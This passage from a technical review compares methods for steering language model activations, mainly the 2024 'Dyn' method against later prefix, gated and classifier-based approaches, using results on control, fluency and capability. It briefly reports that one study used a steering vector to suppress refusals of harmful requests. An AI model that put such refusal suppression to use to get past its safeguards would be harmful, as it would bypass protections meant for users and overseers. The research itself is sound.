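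Some of this decline may come from the steering vectors, which get somewhat shorter after the first few tokens. Dyn gives shorter vectors lower strengths, so its strengths would probably decline a little even if the text hadn't yet taken on the property. Fixed's steering also weakens after the first few tokens, because its multiplier stays constant while the vectors shrink.

The size of the initial peak also depended on $p_{top}$, with lower values giving a sharper peak. At 0.95, Dyn steered too weakly to change the desert answer into French or Chinese, so the model replied in English. Scalena and colleagues name 0.5 as the best value across all tasks, but they used 0.4 in the main two-property comparison and call it the best configuration. The difference may not matter much, but it means that they did some tuning for Dyn too.

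If nearly all the useful steering happens in the first few tokens, steering at a constant strength for the first five or ten tokens and then stopping might work just as well as Dyn. Start comes closest to this much simpler schedule, but it stops too early when the first token is "Due". Without a test of the simpler schedule, we can't tell from the experiments whether Dyn gains anything from measuring the effect of steering at every token.

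## Does the result hold for other models, properties and methods?

Later work has tested parts of the 2024 result, mostly with other steering methods. Zhu and Zhu tested Dyn itself on one newer model, one property at a time, and found no consistent advantage over steering only the first few tokens. The evidence on steering several properties at once is indirect. It supports varying the steering strength with the context, but it also suggests that setting each property's strength separately, as Dyn does, makes results much worse.

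### The limitations the researchers named

Scalena and colleagues name four limitations. They tested a single instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Much of their data was machine-translated. They scored the answers automatically, without human judges. They also made their vectors in only one way, and suggest trying others, such as directions taken from trained classifiers.

The type of model could matter a lot. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested three steering methods, none of them Dyn, on four models, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. Steering was far less effective on the instruction-tuned versions, and less effective on larger models. Mistral-7B-Instruct was therefore a fairly hard case for its size,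 but larger models may be harder still. Dyn could weaken steering further on those models, because it turns down vectors that have little effect.

Machine translation is probably a smaller problem. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) built its language vectors from FLORES, a collection of professionally translated sentences, and could still switch the output language.

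### A direct test of Dyn

Zhu and Zhu use Dyn, which they call "DAS", as a baseline for their own method, Prefix Steering, which steers at constant strength for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt and then stops. The 2024 experiments did not include this simple kind of schedule.

A test on OLMo 3 7B compared Dyn with one- and five-token prefixes, constant strength, linear decay, exponential decay and ACT, a method that sets the strength from a classifier's output on the model's current state. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment, writing politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. None of them involved changing the language or steering two properties together.

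Zhu and Zhu used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to judge whether each answer showed the wanted behaviour. They measured capability by accuracy on the maths problems for the two formatting tasks, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for the other three.

Steering only a short prefix was competitive on all five tasks. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one but generally preserved less capability. Several other schedules sometimes gave stronger control, but none consistently beat short prefixes on both control and capability. Dyn's results appear only as points on a plot, so its exact scores are unavailable.

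The comparison may have been unfair to Dyn, though. Zhu and Zhu scale every steering vector to length 1 and add it at a single layer, but they keep the cap of 2 from the original method, which adds unscaled vectors at every attention head in every layer. For prefixes and constant steering, they chose among strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the model's activations. If that length were 40, for example, the options would be 0.4, 4, 40 and 400, while Dyn would be limited to 2, a twentieth of the average length.

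The strengths used by Kang and colleagues suggest how much this could matter. They also add vectors of length 1 at single layers, and they chose strengths from 4 to 80, depending on the model and the property, all above Dyn's cap of 2. Zhu and Zhu don't mention rescaling the cap to suit their vectors. If they didn't, the probe would be weak too, and Dyn's strengths would often fall well below 2. Their test therefore gives little evidence of how Dyn would do with vectors of the size it was designed for.

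### Why was one token enough?

In a wider comparison that did not include Dyn, Zhu and Zhu tested steering only the first one or five tokens on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. This often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token, while preserving more capability. Yet Start, which also steers only once, mostly failed to change the language in the 2024 experiments. Start and one-token steering seem to alter the same position, because a model predicts the first token of its answer from its state at the last token of the prompt.

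The choice of property probably explains part of the conflict. An answer that begins with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal, but one that begins with "Due" can continue in English. Start also did well on safety in 2024. A five-token prefix might have worked for Italian too, since an answer that begins with "Due tipi di biomi" is much less likely to switch back to English.

A second possible explanation is that the steered state stays available to later tokens. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. Suppose the last token of the prompt, $t$, has weight $a_t$ and contributes the vector $v_t$, and an extra instruction token $p$ would have weight $a_p$ and contribute $v_p$. Steering $t$ has the same effect as adding $p$ if it changes the weight and vector of $t$ to

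$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

The steered token then has the combined effect of both. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, some steering vector achieves this exactly for one attention head, provided everything else stays fixed. They don't prove it for a whole model, and ordinary steering vectors only partly align with the ideal one. But their formatting results fit the idea, because steering at the start affected how the model wrote its final answer after long reasoning.

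The 2024 version of Start may have lost this lasting effect. In its formulas, the model processes the whole text again at each step. If the code did this, with no steering after the first step, the steered state would be lost and only the word "Due" would remain. If the code stored and reused the steered state, that state could still affect later tokens. The paper doesn't specify which the code did.

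Strength is a third candidate. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu estimate how strongly to steer a single position $j$ in order to match steering a set of positions $S$ at strength $\lambda$:

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If 20 positions have equal weight, a single position needs 20 times the strength to match them all. Scalena and colleagues never went above 4 for Start, whereas *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) went up to 80 for a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token, compared with 5 across all prompt tokens. But more strength might not have helped Start. At 4, its answer about deserts began in English.

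Despite the conflict over one token, the two studies agree that most of the useful steering happens early. Dyn's steering strengths peaked over the first few tokens in the 2024 study, and Zhu and Zhu cite this as consistent with their findings. They leave open whether measuring the text at each token adds anything.

There is some evidence that it can. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix both the steering strength and the share of tokens to steer, so that methods differ only in which tokens they choose. At each token, their method CLABS measures how far the model's activations point towards the wanted property and subtracts this from a target, giving an error $e_t$. It then steers with probability

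$$p_t = \text{clip}(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t;\ 0,\ 1)$$

where $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent errors, $p_0$ sets the overall rate, $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ control how strongly the method responds, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A lasting drift away from the property therefore attracts more steering than a single stray word.

On two base models and three target behaviours, CLABS and a simpler version without the running average changed behaviour more and preserved fluency better than other ways of choosing the same number of tokens to steer. CLABS had the largest advantage when it could steer only a few tokens, which supports Dyn's idea of steering where the text needs it. However, CLABS measures the property directly, while Dyn infers the need for steering from a change in predictions.

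### Can constant strengths combine several properties?

Kang and colleagues had some success without changing the steering strength. They steered four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. One vector set the output language, one suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and one made answers shorter. They added each vector at the layer that suited it, which was earlier for language than for the other two. Van der Weij and colleagues had also found in 2024 that adding vectors at separate layers worked better than merging them.

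They scored each combination with a harmonic mean, which punishes failure on any one measure. If a method scores 0.9 for language, 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for brevity, the ordinary average is 0.70, but the harmonic mean is only

$$\frac{3}{1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3} = 0.54$$

On average, steering language and suppressing refusals together beat prompting in all four models. Steering language and conciseness together generally did worse than prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Combining all three vectors beat prompting again. But prompting was especially weak in the tests with harmful requests, because the models often refused despite the added instructions. Steering's advantage there may not extend to harmless properties, for which a model usually follows the prompt.

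These results show that constant strengths can work, at least in short answers. Without the conciseness vector, answers stopped at 64 tokens, so any damage that builds up later would not appear. The method also needed a search over four layers and five strengths for each property in each model, which is the kind of search Dyn is meant to avoid. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the best strength may depend on context and need to change during generation.

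They link their success to the angles between the vectors. Those for language, refusal and conciseness were all nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so they should hardly interfere with one another. Language and conciseness overlapped slightly in later layers, which might explain why that pair was less reliable.

However, orthogonality is a weak guide to side effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered one behaviour and measured another in 1,176 tests across four models. The correlation between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the behaviour the other controls was 0.29. It dropped to 0.04 when Raj measured the size of the effect regardless of its direction. Two vectors can be at right angles where they enter the model, and one can still affect the behaviour the other controls, because later layers don't process them separately.

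### Can each strength be set separately?

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, provide the clearest evidence on this. They train small formulas, called gates, to set the strength of each vector from the model's current activations. For property $a$ at layer $l$, the strength is

$$\alpha_l^{a} = w_l^{a} \cdot h_l + b_l^{a}$$

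where $h_l$ is the residual stream and training sets the numbers $w_l^a$ and $b_l^a$. The steering vectors themselves stay fixed. Unlike Dyn, the gates need training examples, but no extra runs of the model during generation.

Gurgurov and colleagues paired 9 languages with 14 behaviours, such as being formal, funny or truthful, and tested all 126 pairs on nine models. They trained some gates separately for each property. In the joint version, they trained the gates for both properties again with both vectors active, on answers that showed both properties. In the sequential version, they kept the first gate fixed and trained only the second in its presence. The scores are harmonic means out of 100:

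| Method | Average | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Sequentially trained gates | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

Separate gates beat constant strength by 15.2 points, which may support adapting the strength to the text, as Dyn does. Some of the gain may instead come from the gates' ability to use different strengths in different layers, since the constant method used the same strength in all of them. Two other methods that adapt to the text did slightly worse than constant strength on average. ORBIT rotates activations towards the wanted properties and adjusts itself at each token without training, and K-Steering is the classifier-based method of Oozeer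 and colleagues.

Training the gates together added another 17.7 points. Dyn has no equivalent because it tests each vector alone, which Gurgurov and colleagues criticise. Even their separately trained gates have an advantage over Dyn, since they respond to activations that the other vector has already changed in earlier layers. Those gates still did not match prompting.

In their analysis of one Llama model, joint training made the two gates more active together, but the share of cases in which the gates' strengths had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. This means one gate often steered towards its property while the other steered away from its own. Dyn can't do this, because its strengths are never negative.

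With the sequential gates, letting only the second gate adapt to the first gave about three quarters of the gain from joint training. A similar approach might improve Dyn, which could calculate the first strength, apply it, and then measure what the second vector adds. For two properties, this would take five runs per token instead of four, because the second comparison needs a new baseline run with only the first vector applied. The second comparison would also have to wait for the first.

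These results are only indirect evidence about Dyn, because Gurgurov and colleagues didn't test it. They also tuned the constant strengths separately for each property. Testing a pair of constant strengths tuned together would show how much of the joint gates' advantage comes from varying the strength and how much from fitting the two vectors to work together.

### Does steering damage other abilities?

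Scalena and colleagues ran no capability benchmarks, so they couldn't tell whether steering made the model answer questions less accurately, since an answer can be in fluent Italian and still be wrong.

Raj measured this kind of damage for constant-strength steering. The tests covered seven behaviours in four instruction-tuned models, including a later version of the Mistral model from 2024. For each behaviour, in both directions, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a limit. Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. To pass, it had to keep its effect on behaviour and stay within the same limit:

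| Allowed loss of accuracy | Settings with any steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, steering kept its effect on behaviour in 23 of 24 settings but usually failed the capability test. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because the test required the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, which is hard with a margin of one point.

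Such losses don't always show up in perplexity. With the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of only 6.63%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. The maths result is noisy, because Raj used just 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Still, it is a reason for caution about Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proposal to choose the strength that best brings out a concept while keeping the increase in cross-entropy below a threshold. A 6.63% rise in perplexity is an increase in cross-entropy of only about 0.06.

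Perplexity isn't a reliable measure of fluency either. Macocco and colleagues note that it can be low for repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and high for good writing in an unusual style. They found that a simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency more closely. "Upon having having having having having having the occasion" scores only 4/9, or 0.44, because "having" appears six times.

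They also compared an automatic judge's scores with human ratings, a step missing from the 2024 study. The researchers rated about 1,200 answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model, gave the same fluency score on a scale from 0 to 2 about 85% of the time. Agreement was weaker on whether answers followed the instructions. Automatic scoring can therefore be good enough for fluency, but this result doesn't validate the classifiers or the perplexity measure that Scalena and colleagues used.

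Adjusting the steering strength may protect a model's other abilities. Gurgurov and colleagues tested two Llama models on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The models averaged 70.7% without steering, 41.6% when steered on two properties at constant strength, and 63.9% with the jointly trained gates. Dyn might bring a similar benefit, since it also steers very little once the text shows the wanted properties. But unlike Dyn, the gates were trained on examples to learn when to steer less. On an exam question, a strong vector could easily change the predicted answer, which would make Dyn steer harder.
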